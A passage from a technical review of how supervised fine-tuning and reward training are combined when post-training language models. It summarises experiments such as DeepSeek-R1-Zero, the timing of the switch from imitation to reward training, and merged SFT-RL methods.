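The penalty seems to be only part of the problem, because when the team weakened it by lowering $\beta$, results in mathematics improved only slightly. The comparisons may also have caused some of the trouble. Their answers came from a Llama model that had already imitated 1,000 worked solutions, so many pairs probably compared one worked solution with another. Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall without making either of them more likely than the one-line reply that a base model tends to give.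 Such comparisons also suit a model that has imitated worked solutions, because they cover the kinds of mistakes it will make.

*Zephyr* (2023) describes a similar failure in a chatbot built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model. GPT-3.5 generated the demonstrations, which were about 200,000 conversations. The comparisons came from GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers to 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 also judged the results. On one test it scored each model out of 10, and on another it compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

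| Training | Score out of 10 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Demonstrations only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Demonstrations, then imitation of the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Demonstrations, then comparisons | 7.00 | 86.1% |

A gap of 55 points in win rate leaves little doubt that this base model needed demonstrations before it could make good use of comparisons between other models' answers. The paper goes further and concludes that a model can't learn from such feedback at all without imitating first. The table doesn't quite support that, because it has no score for the untrained base model, and the comparisons may have helped a little.

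### Learning to use a tool

Checkable rewards can also fail without imitation when a task requires a form of output that the base model hardly ever produces. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on several tasks, including answering questions with a search engine. To search, the model has to write a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its inputs.

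When Wang and colleagues applied reward training to the search task without any SFT, the share of correctly formatted outputs fell during training, and more and more answers ran on until they hit the length limit. They published curves for these errors but no accuracy score, so it is unclear how much performance suffered. The failures resemble the rambling replies in Chu and colleagues' failed card-game runs.

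The same base model improved on two tasks without imitation. Training with checkable rewards alone raised its accuracy on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, from 6.5% to 25.8%. A separate run raised its score on a test of following precise instructions from 46.0% to 86.2%. Both tasks require only ordinary text, which the base model could already write.

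### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known model to skip SFT, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is much larger. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained it from a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. They suspected that human demonstrations would limit what the model could discover, partly because written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to them.

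The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding, science or logic. A program rewarded correct results and the correct use of markers to separate reasoning from the final answer. GRPO then reinforced the better answers. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

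R1-Zero was a poor product, though. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It followed precise instructions 46.6% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the base model. The team therefore brought demonstrations back for its successor, DeepSeek-R1, mainly to improve the user experience.

Most of these demonstrations came from R1-Zero's own answers. The team kept answers that were correct and readable, then had people and another model rewrite them in a more conversational style. R1 first imitated several thousand demonstrations, then trained on checkable rewards for reasoning, then imitated a larger and more varied set of demonstrations, and finally trained on a mixture of checkable rewards and scores from reward models. The table shows percentage scores after each stage.

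| Test | R1-Zero | R1: first imitation | R1: reasoning rewards | R1: second imitation | R1: final rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Precise instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (win rate) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

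After the first imitation stage, R1 was far behind R1-Zero in mathematics, which the team attributes to the small number of demonstrations. Even so, those few thousand examples produced an improvement on the AIME about 70% as large as R1-Zero's. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero by only two points on that test and was still behind it on the Chinese olympiad and in science. R1 was much better at following instructions, handling open-ended requests, and competitive programming, where its rating was 2,029 to R1-Zero's 1,444. These gains can't all be credited to imitation, because R1's training also had more stages and more varied data.

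R1-Zero skipped a separate imitation stage, but it had arguably still learned from demonstrations, because in pretraining it learned to predict many worked answers. Guo and colleagues note that its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

Smaller base models have had mixed results without imitation. The DeepSeek team's early attempts with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models made no meaningful progress. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1's results, lists a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME through direct reward training. The same base model reached 72.6% by imitating answers from R1. This strongly supports imitation when a much better model is available as a teacher, but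 it doesn't show that the smaller model needed demonstrations to improve.

Model size alone also doesn't determine how well a model does without imitation. The survey lists Xiaomi's MiMo, which has only 7 billion parameters and reached 56.4% through direct reward training, nearly ten points more than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two projects used different training methods and questions, but the base models' pretraining probably explains much of the gap.

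### Reward training before pretraining is finished

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested the role of pretraining more directly in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026). They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. They then trained three copies of each checkpoint: one with checkable rewards, one by imitation, and one by imitation followed by rewards. They trained every copy until it stopped improving.

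Reward training raised the share of correct answers on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18% for a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens. For checkpoints trained on 10 billion tokens or more, reward training alone beat imitation and matched the usual sequence of imitation followed by rewards, although it provided no worked solutions.

On some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reward training worked or failed depending on the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a run. The 18% comes from runs that worked. In one failed run, the reward during training looked nearly the same as in a successful run, but on new problems the model earned credit only for correct formatting. A developer trying this on such an early checkpoint would need several runs and a separate set of test problems.

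Harder problems weakened the case for skipping imitation. On competition mathematics, direct reward training still improved the model, but it stayed behind imitation followed by rewards at every checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **A larger model.** A model with 4 billion parameters started from a higher score and finished with a higher score, but reward training didn't improve it by any more than the small one.
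- **More mathematics in pretraining.** Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining made reward training much more effective. It then matched imitation alone and came closer to the two-stage sequence.

Some of the added text was worked solutions to competition-style problems, so the second remedy moved some of the demonstrations into pretraining instead of doing without them.

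The comparison also depends on the number of demonstrations. In the main experiments, the model imitated one solution per problem, but the dataset contained about 23 per problem on average. When the model imitated all of them, imitation followed by reward training gave the most accurate single answers, while imitation alone gave the best results when the model could try each problem 8 or 32 times. Direct reward training is therefore most attractive when a developer has many problems with known answers but few worked solutions.

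This seems to conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that demonstrations work best when data are scarce. But that finding applies to fewer than 1,000 examples of any kind, while Bansal and colleagues had about 80,000 grade-school problems, each with an answer the program could check. Reward training could use all of those problems without needing written solutions.

### What imitation costs

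Bansal and colleagues found that training a model to imitate solutions to mathematics problems lowered its average score on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, whether it imitated one solution per problem or many. Direct reward training left those scores almost unchanged.

The loss may come partly from the settings. The team used a learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the model, that was 40 times higher for imitation than for reward training. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference in their agents, where SFT typically changed the model's parameters three to seven times as much as reward training did.

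Reward training on a narrow task can also damage a model's other abilities. When Wang and colleagues trained their base model only to follow instructions, again without SFT, its AIME accuracy fell from 6.5% to zero. R1-Zero, in turn, got worse at following instructions. A developer therefore needs to test for such losses even without an imitation stage.

Imitation may also affect how much a model explores afterwards. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If reward training raises pass@1 but not pass@32, it has mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Bansal and colleagues found that reward training after imitation raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. When they applied rewards directly to the base model, both measures rose substantially.

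They suggest that imitation had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, leaving the model less to discover. But from 10 billion tokens on, both routes ended with about the same pass@32 on grade-school mathematics. Imitation seems to have supplied gains that would otherwise have had to come from reward training, and there is little sign here that it lowered the final score.

### What the base model already has to be able to do

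Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of training. Raghavendra et al. and *Zephyr* both used fixed comparisons between answers written by other models. DeepSeek and Bansal et al. used checkable rewards on answers that the model had just produced. A useful experiment would train a base model on comparisons between its own fresh answers, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of where the answers came from.

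There is a good reason to expect fresh answers to help. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers to it, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

With a success rate of 2% and 32 answers, the number Bansal and colleagues used, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 48%. GRPO has a correct answer to reinforce on nearly half of such problems, and each success makes the next more likely. With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 3%, and most of the computation is wasted. The same base model can therefore be ready for grade-school problems but not for competition problems.

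Drawing more samples isn't a complete substitute for a better starting point. Bansal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems that it solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. Sampling 64 answers per problem instead of 5 reduced the number of training steps it needed, but its final accuracy was about the same.

The base model also needs to produce answers in the right format often enough. DeepSeek made this easier by describing a simple format in the prompt and rewarding the model separately for using it. Bansal and colleagues also gave a small reward for format. Such a reward can work when the base model already gets the format right some of the time. Wang and colleagues' search requests were more complicated, and demonstrations were a more direct way to teach them.

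A developer can check much of this before deciding. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reward training generally had a higher pass@k after it, which fits the theoretical idea that reward training depends on coverage. They don't give a score above which imitation becomes unnecessary, and their evidence comes from mathematics and models of 1 and 4 billion parameters. But sampling a few dozen answers to each of a set of typical problems takes little compute, and it shows how often the base model succeeds and whether its failures come from the form of its answers or their content.

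If the problem is the form of the model's answers, a small number of demonstrations is often better than none. Raghavendra and colleagues needed at most 1,000 to fix the form for grade-school mathematics. Skipping imitation makes more sense when the base model already gives usable answers, a program can check them reliably, and good demonstrations are hard to get.

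## How long should imitation run before reward training begins?

A developer who keeps the imitation stage has to decide when to end it. Accuracy alone is an unreliable guide, because in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' invented arithmetic, models with the same accuracy after SFT can end up far apart after reward training. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that a model trained only by imitation usually needs several passes through its demonstrations, but that the same amount may be too much for a model that will train on rewards afterwards.

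The direct way to find the best switch point is to save several checkpoints during SFT, start reward training from each one, and compare the final models. Most experiments of this kind use checkable rewards, and their results differ on the best time to switch.

### Starting score and room to improve

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, split the final result into two parts. The first is the score $P_{\text{SFT}}$ that the model has reached when imitation stops. The second is the improvement that reward training can still add, which they call plasticity. The two add up to a ceiling $A$:

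$$A = P_{\text{SFT}} + \text{room to improve}.$$

More imitation normally raises the model's score but reduces how much reward training can then improve it, so imitation is worth continuing only while the score rises faster than that potential gain falls.

The ceiling is the score that reward training would approach with unlimited computation. Ding and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to the scores they recorded during reward training. Without a small offset that was zero in most of their fits, the curve is

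$$P(x) = P_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{A - P_{\text{SFT}}}{1 + (x/C)^{-B}}.$$

Here $x$ is the computation spent on reward training, $C$ is the amount needed for half the total improvement, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises. A model that starts at 77.3 and has a ceiling of 84.0 would reach about 80.7 when $x = C$. The team fitted each curve to the earlier part of a run and checked it on the rest, where its predictions were typically off by about 0.9 points.

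Their main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on up to 889,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for some checkpoints trained on the largest dataset.

| Passes through the data | Score after SFT | Room to improve | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69.2 | 13.4 | 82.5 |
| 0.6 | 73.0 | 7.1 | 80.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
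| 2 | 76.5 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 6.7 | 84.0 |
| 6 | 77.7 | 5.4 | 83.1 |
| 8 | 76.2 | 7.8 | 84.0 |

Ding and colleagues advise developers to watch the loss on demonstrations held out from training. They call training stable while this loss is within 2% of its lowest value, and mildly overfitted once it has risen by 2% to 10%. They recommend switching in the stable period and consider mild overfitting acceptable for some datasets. Severe overfitting, after about 30 passes through 102,000 easy demonstrations, sharply lowered the performance ceiling.

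The case against switching early is weaker than their summary suggests. They contrast the peak of 84.0 with a ceiling of 80.7 from an early checkpoint, but the earliest checkpoint had a ceiling of 82.5. Reaching the peak took twenty times as much SFT computation and added 1.5 points, which is not much more than the curve's typical error. The estimates also fluctuate. With a random sample of 102,000 demonstrations, three successive checkpoints had ceilings of 79.7, 77.5 and 79.3. These results are too noisy to support anything more exact than a broad window for switching.

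The number of demonstrations mattered more than the timing. With only 1,000 demonstrations, the ceiling was highest after one pass, at 77.0, and fell to 75.9 after five. Reward training without imitation had a ceiling of 77.3, so this small dataset brought no lasting benefit however long the model trained on it.

The evidence for waiting was clearer with a weaker model. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters initially solved about 2% of the problems, and 3% after reward training alone. The best final score was 65.5 when the team switched from imitation to rewards before the held-out loss had levelled off, and 70.4 when they switched in the stable period. The model reached both scores within 200 steps of reward training; they are not estimated ceilings.

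The team also checked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 55,000 demonstrations and three switch points:

| Switch point | Score after SFT | Best score after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 59.8 | 74.5 |
| 172 steps, loss still falling | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| 1,720 steps, loss flat | 78.6 | 79.8 |

The order matches their advice, but ten times as much imitation added only one point to the final score. Reward training again lasted only 200 steps, which favours models that start with higher scores, because a model that starts lower may need longer to catch up. None of the three checkpoints was overfitted, so the test doesn't measure the danger of switching too late.

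Late switching did help outside mathematics. On a graduate-level science test, the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 51% when it switched after 0.2 passes and at 57% when it switched after six. Nearly all of the higher score came from imitation. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that long imitation of worked mathematics can improve performance on other subjects.

### When a higher score leads to a worse model

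Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, looked for cases in which more imitation raises a model's score before reward training but lowers its score afterwards. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using GRPO with checkable rewards, and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

Repeating the same demonstrations was one reliable way to raise a model's score after SFT without improving its score after reward training. The 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's score after SFT kept rising for four passes, but its score after reward training stopped improving after two. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the score after SFT rose substantially while the score after reward training went down. In one comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on varied demonstrations without repetition gave a score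 about 5% lower than training on repeated ones after SFT, but about 6% higher after reward training.

Short demonstrations had a similar effect. They resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them and improves its score quickly. But it then gains less from reward training than a model trained on solutions of mixed length.

In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two passes through half of the demonstrations beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reward training. Their findings agree with Ding and colleagues' more than the papers' titles suggest. Both teams found that a model can benefit from seeing its demonstrations more than once and that heavy overfitting eventually harms it. You can't tell from the score after SFT when that harm begins, because the score often keeps rising.

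A high score isn't a bad sign in itself, though. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a form of SFT designed to protect structure that a model acquired in pretraining. On models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the checkpoints that scored best after SFT generally stayed ahead after reward training. *PriFT* (2026) found more mixed results. A modified SFT loss called DFT produced a better checkpoint than ordinary SFT, but that checkpoint gained less from reward training, while the paper's own loss did well at both stages. How a model reached its score seems to matter as well as the score.

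### Better predictors than accuracy

Kang and colleagues tested two alternatives to ordinary accuracy, or pass@1. One was the loss on held-out demonstrations. The other was pass@64. To estimate it, they sampled $n = 256$ answers to each problem, counted the number $c$ that were correct, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the 256 are all wrong.

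Suppose one checkpoint solves a hard problem once in 256 attempts and another solves it four times. Their pass@1 scores on that problem are 0.4% and 1.6%, a difference that would hardly show in an average, but their pass@64 scores are 25% and 69%. The second checkpoint will give GRPO a correct answer to reinforce much more often, so pass@64 shows a difference that matters for the next stage.

The table shows how well each measurement ranked SFT models by their final scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

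| What varied during SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama, 8 billion | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral, 12 billion | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Selection of demonstrations | Llama, 8 billion | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Selection of demonstrations | Mistral, 12 billion | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

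Each figure comes from only 10 to 17 finetuned versions of a model. The team also left Qwen3 out of these tests because its final scores hardly varied in the main setup. But Qwen3 was the model whose score after SFT was least useful as a guide, so it would have been a hard test for the new predictors.

Held-out loss couldn't rank different selections of demonstrations because each selection had its own held-out examples, and some examples are harder to predict than others. Ding and colleagues avoided this by testing every model on the same 199 solutions. Across their five main datasets, a lower minimum loss was associated with a higher ceiling (correlation −0.92). That helps a developer choose a dataset, but it is separate from the evidence comparing checkpoints within one dataset.

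### Agents, tools and invented biographies

Experiments outside ordinary mathematics problems have produced three different answers about timing. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model to navigate the screens of a simulated app. The model first imitated correct clicks for one to five passes. It then trained with GRPO on a reward that a program calculated from action type, click position, icon choice and format.

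The model that had imitated for only one pass began reward training with the lowest reward, learned fastest and finished with the highest reward. The researchers suggest that its habits were weaker and could still change. However, their evidence is the reward during training, and they don't report how each of the five models performed on new screens.

For models learning to use tools, both early and late switching failed. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, took a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that already reasoned at length and taught it to run computer code while solving mathematics problems. It imitated a stronger model's solutions for up to 16 passes. The team then started reward training from three checkpoints:

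- **After one pass,** the model called the tool often but to little purpose. It repeated checks or went round in loops, and its accuracy had dropped. Reward training reinforced these habits and eventually collapsed.
- **After eight passes,** the model had learned to use results from the tool in its reasoning. Reward training worked.
- **After 16 passes,** its pass@1 was higher than after eight, but reward training collapsed again.

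The late failure seems to have had a technical cause. Reinforcement learning systems commonly use one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the updates, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same words. A larger mismatch makes the updates less reliable, and after 16 passes it was about five times as large as after eight. Qianjia Cheng and colleagues think the model had begun to copy accidental features of its teacher's writing and produced more words to which it assigned very low probabilities.

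Reward training could collapse after too much imitation, but it also failed when the team made four updates from each batch of answers. It became stable when they made one update and then sampled fresh answers. A more stable algorithm might therefore have trained the late checkpoint without collapsing.

Long imitation did no harm in Cheng, Yin and colleagues' *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025). They invented biographies so that the facts couldn't have appeared in the pretraining data of their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. SFT taught the model to recall some facts from memory and, separately, to find others in the prompt. Reward training then used questions that required both skills, such as what the business partner of a magazine's new editor does for a living.

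Sitao Cheng and colleagues started reward training after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Results were poor from the 1,000-step checkpoint, much better from the 2,000-step one, and peaked at around 3,000 steps. By 4,000 steps the training loss had fallen from about 0.05 to 0.0004, so the model had almost memorized its demonstrations, but the final results stayed about the same. Its entropy, or the spread of its probabilities, had nearly halved, but this didn't stop it from exploring, which researchers often worry about when entropy is low.

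The content of the demonstrations mattered more than the starting score. On questions involving a relationship that appeared in no training question, a model that had learned the two skills separately scored 22% before reward training and 51% after. A model that had imitated answers to the combined questions started slightly higher, at 26%, but reached only 33%.

### Why the best moment varies

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring training in passes over the dataset. After 0.2 passes, Ding and colleagues' "early" checkpoint had already been trained on about 184,000 demonstrations, once each, while their smallest dataset supplied 1,000 demonstrations, five times each. The first model had far more material and no chance to memorize it by repetition. A rule like "switch after one pass" would mean very different amounts of training in these two cases. Advice based on held-out loss transfers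 better because that loss responds directly to repetition.

Memorizing can also help or hurt, depending on the task. In the biography experiment, the model had to memorize invented facts, then combine them in ways it hadn't practised during reward training. In the screen-navigation experiment, the model had learned particular routes through imitation but had to work out others during reward training, so strong habits would be a greater handicap there. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by changing only the task.

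How long imitation should run also depends on the starting model. Ding and colleagues used base models, which had much to learn from demonstrations. The tool-using model already reasoned well without tools, and the first pass of imitation disrupted that ability before further passes restored it. Switching to reward training during such a dip is risky, even when switching slightly later would work well.

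The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may explain as much as any of these. Ding and colleagues started two algorithms from the same late SFT checkpoint. Ordinary GRPO collapsed, but a version that skips problems where the model's answers are all correct or all wrong improved steadily to 78.1, above the best score from imitation alone. From the first result alone, they might have concluded that they had imitated for too long. Kang and colleagues used ordinary GRPO throughout, which may be one reason they found late checkpoints more disappointing.

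### What to measure before switching

The table lists the measurements a developer could take during SFT and the experiments that support them.

| Measurement | Sign that the model is ready | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out demonstrations | It is flat or has just begun to rise | Ding and colleagues: models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues: 26 finetuned versions of two models |
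| Pass@64 | It is at its highest | Kang and colleagues: the same 26 versions, and 29 that differed in their selection of demonstrations |
| Pass@8 and answer length | Pass@8 has risen, and the model hasn't begun to copy its teacher's length | Qianjia Cheng and colleagues: three checkpoints of one model |
| Mismatch between generating and training programs | It is still small | Qianjia Cheng and colleagues: a comparison made to explain a collapse, not to predict one |
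| Entropy | None established | Sitao Cheng and colleagues: a large drop did no harm in one small model |
| Pass@1 | It is high, but this is a weak sign | Kang and colleagues: it explained 43% of the variation in final scores for one model |

Held-out loss takes the least compute of the well-supported measurements because it requires no sampling. But a developer can recognize its lowest point only after passing it. The practical solution is to save checkpoints regularly, train until the loss has clearly started rising, and then return to the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

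Pass@k takes more compute, especially when answers are long, but it directly measures whether the model can find correct answers for rewards to reinforce. Bansal and colleagues' results on pretraining checkpoints also support using it. Pass@k requires checking which answers are correct, which is easy with an answer key. Before training on human comparisons, someone would have to decide what counts as a good answer, and that judge's errors would affect the measurement. Kang and colleagues leave open whether their predictors work for DPO.

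They suggest using the two measurements together. A developer can first discard any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then rank the rest by pass@64. To predict final scores, the developer also needs a few complete runs of reward training. When Kang and colleagues used five finetuned versions of Llama to calibrate a prediction from both measurements, it explained 94% of the variation among the other eleven. With three versions, it explained 86%. For Mistral, the same method explained only 72% with five versions.

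Each of those runs took up to five days on a machine with eight GPUs. Cutting them short would save time but could easily favour the wrong checkpoint. In the screen-navigation experiment, the eventual winner started in last place, so a developer who compared the models after the first few steps would have discarded it.

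## What happens if the stages are reversed or merged?

Imitation usually comes before reward training, but a developer could put it afterwards or train on both signals at once. Putting imitation last would be convenient for adding knowledge to a model that reward training has already improved. Merging the two would remove the need to choose when to switch. Most experiments on these alternatives train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics with checkable rewards.

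### Imitation after reward training

In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried both orders on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitation only | 47.3% |
| Reward training only | 49.4% |
| Imitation, then reward training | 52.5% |
| Reward training, then imitation | 37.4% |
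| Reward training, then imitation with a KL penalty | 38.3% |

The model lost 12 points when it was trained to imitate after reward training, which left it only slightly better than it was at the start. It also finished 10 points below the model that had only imitated. If imitation had only overwritten what the model learned from rewards, the two models should have finished with about the same score. Reward training seems to have made the model worse at learning from demonstrations.

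Fu and colleagues tried to explain this using the model's entropy. Reward training left the model nearly certain of each next word. When imitation began, entropy jumped and accuracy fell sharply. Entropy then declined slowly and levelled off after about 90 steps. In a base model, imitation raised entropy only briefly before a long decline, during which accuracy improved. The team concludes that reward training reduces a model's capacity to learn from later training. But entropy should jump whenever a confident model has to imitate unfamiliar text, so the curves are better evidence of when the damage happened than of its cause.

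The imitation stage may also have been too weak. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) reran Fu and colleagues' ordinary SFT with the published settings, and the model scored 48.3% on a slightly different set of tests. With a learning rate ten times higher and smaller batches, it scored 53.8%. If the reversal test used the slower published settings, the model may have needed more time to recover. The tool-using model in the previous section also lost accuracy after one pass of imitation and regained it later.

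### Is the order itself to blame?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, suggest that SFT causes the damage because it changes the model so much. They found that SFT moved the parameters in every layer much further from their starting values than reward training did.

Undoing a random half of those changes after training lowered the reward-trained model's average accuracy from 35.5% to 29.9%, but the SFT model's only from 29.3% to 28.4%. So reward training makes small changes that are mostly necessary, while SFT makes large ones that are often redundant. A later SFT stage could therefore destroy useful changes from reward training while making others that are hardly needed.

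This remains a hypothesis, and Yuan and colleagues say the pattern might reverse if reward training made the larger changes. The size of the changes also depends partly on the learning rate, which the developer chooses. Fu and colleagues' results are evidence that size isn't the whole explanation. They used a KL penalty to discourage imitation from moving the model's answers far from where reward training had left them, but it recovered less than one point. A stronger penalty might have recovered more, but it would also have made the demonstrations harder to learn.

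The source of the answers may matter as much as the size of the update. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) argues that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT because the data is on-policy, not because of reinforcement learning itself, and reports that approximately on-policy data can also reduce forgetting. Fu and colleagues' demonstrations came from another model, so they were off-policy.

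A similar loss can occur without any reward training. A model trained with SFT to write critiques lost most of its gain after further SFT on demonstrations from another dataset. DeepSeek avoided the problem in R1's second imitation stage. It sampled new reasoning demonstrations from the reward-trained checkpoint, then used them to train the base model instead of continuing from that checkpoint.

Yuan and colleagues' own method, MIFO, repeatedly puts imitation after reward training, but keeps each imitation stage small. The model imitates solutions only to problems it usually fails, and learns only from the words it is most uncertain about. The parameters that reward training changed most stay frozen during imitation. The team reports that MIFO outperforms earlier methods with 1.5% as many demonstrations as the previous best method used. However, each imitation stage is followed by more reward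 training, which could repair some of the damage.

Large updates on unfamiliar answers therefore seem a more likely cause than the order of the stages. A direct test would train a model with rewards, then train it to imitate its own correct answers in one run and another model's correct answers in a second, keeping the parameter changes equally large in both.

### Preferences during pretraining

A developer can also introduce preferences while the model is still learning to predict text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using models of about 124 million parameters. Automatic scorers, rather than people, rated the pretraining text for toxic language, personal information or badly styled code.

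The best of their five methods put a tag before each passage to mark it as good or bad. The model still learned from all the text, and the researchers later prompted it with the "good" tag. This reduced unwanted content by up to a factor of ten. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by finetuning on feedback, perhaps because the model had no established behavior to unlearn.

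Some work from 2025 and 2026 brings rewards into pretraining without using preferences. Bansal and colleagues describe methods in which a model writes out its reasoning before it predicts the next word. Another method they describe scores the model's reasoning about the next sentence against the actual text. The reward in these methods comes from the text, not from human judgments, so they can't show whether Korbak and colleagues' result holds for larger models.

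Bansal and colleagues successfully applied checkable rewards to early pretraining checkpoints, which shows that rewards can help before pretraining ends. But such rewards help only once a model produces some correct answers, whereas a tag works on text that other people wrote. The best time to start could therefore be quite different for the two methods.

### How merged methods work

The simplest way to merge imitation with reward training is to add the two losses:

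$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta),$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of imitation. In a preliminary test with equal weights, Fu and colleagues found that this made more efficient use of training than one stage after the other.

Two other papers reported worse results from merging the stages. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same Qwen model and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests. Adding the SFT loss to reward training gave 40.1%, compared with 45.5% for rewards alone and 44.1% for imitation alone. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed mixture earned less reward than either reward training alone or the usual sequence.

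Huang and colleagues again blame the size of the updates. A demonstration from another model contains many words that the model in training considers unlikely. These words produce large updates, which can outweigh the smaller ones from rewards. Merged methods differ mainly in how they prevent this.

Fu and colleagues' method, SRFT, adjusts the balance between the imitation and reward losses according to the model's entropy. It averaged 59.1% on their five tests, compared with 52.5% for imitation followed by reward training.

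In Huang and colleagues' method, Prefix-RFT, the model writes seven answers to a problem from scratch and an eighth that continues from the opening of a demonstration. Training treats that opening as if the model had written it. If the eighth answer succeeds where most of the others fail, the model becomes much more likely to produce the opening. If the model can already solve the problem alone, the opening has little effect. To limit the size of the updates, the method trains on only the words in the opening that the model is most uncertain about.

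The model sees a random share of each demonstration, between a fixed upper limit and a lower limit that falls during training. If the upper limit is 90%, the lower limit also starts at 90%, so the model at first sees nearly the whole demonstration. Halfway through training, the share varies between 45% and 90%, and by the end it varies between almost nothing and 90%. The average falls from 90% to about 45%, so the model writes more of the solution itself but never stops using demonstrations.

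Prefix-RFT averaged 51.8%, compared with 48.2% for imitation followed by rewards.

**Switching by problem.** UPT (Lv et al., 2025) chooses between the two signals separately for each problem. According to Limozin and colleagues, the model imitates a demonstration if all its own answers are wrong, and otherwise trains with GRPO. With eight answers per problem, the chance of imitation is 85% when the model's success rate is 2%, 43% at 10%, and 6% at 30%. Imitation therefore fades out on each problem as the model gets better at that problem, much as critiques do in Critique-GRPO.

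**Selecting the helpful part of imitation.** Chen and colleagues' method, BRIDGE, starts from the idea that only some of what a demonstration teaches will raise the reward. It tries to find that part during training:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters $w$ to the model's ordinary parameters $\theta$.
2. Update $\theta$ with a weighted mixture of imitation and reward training.
3. Keep a second set of ordinary parameters, $\hat\theta$, and update it with rewards alone.
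4. Compare the two versions on the same sampled answers, and adjust $w$ to increase

$$(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,w) + \lambda\big[J_{\text{RL}}(\theta,w) - J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta,w)\big].$$

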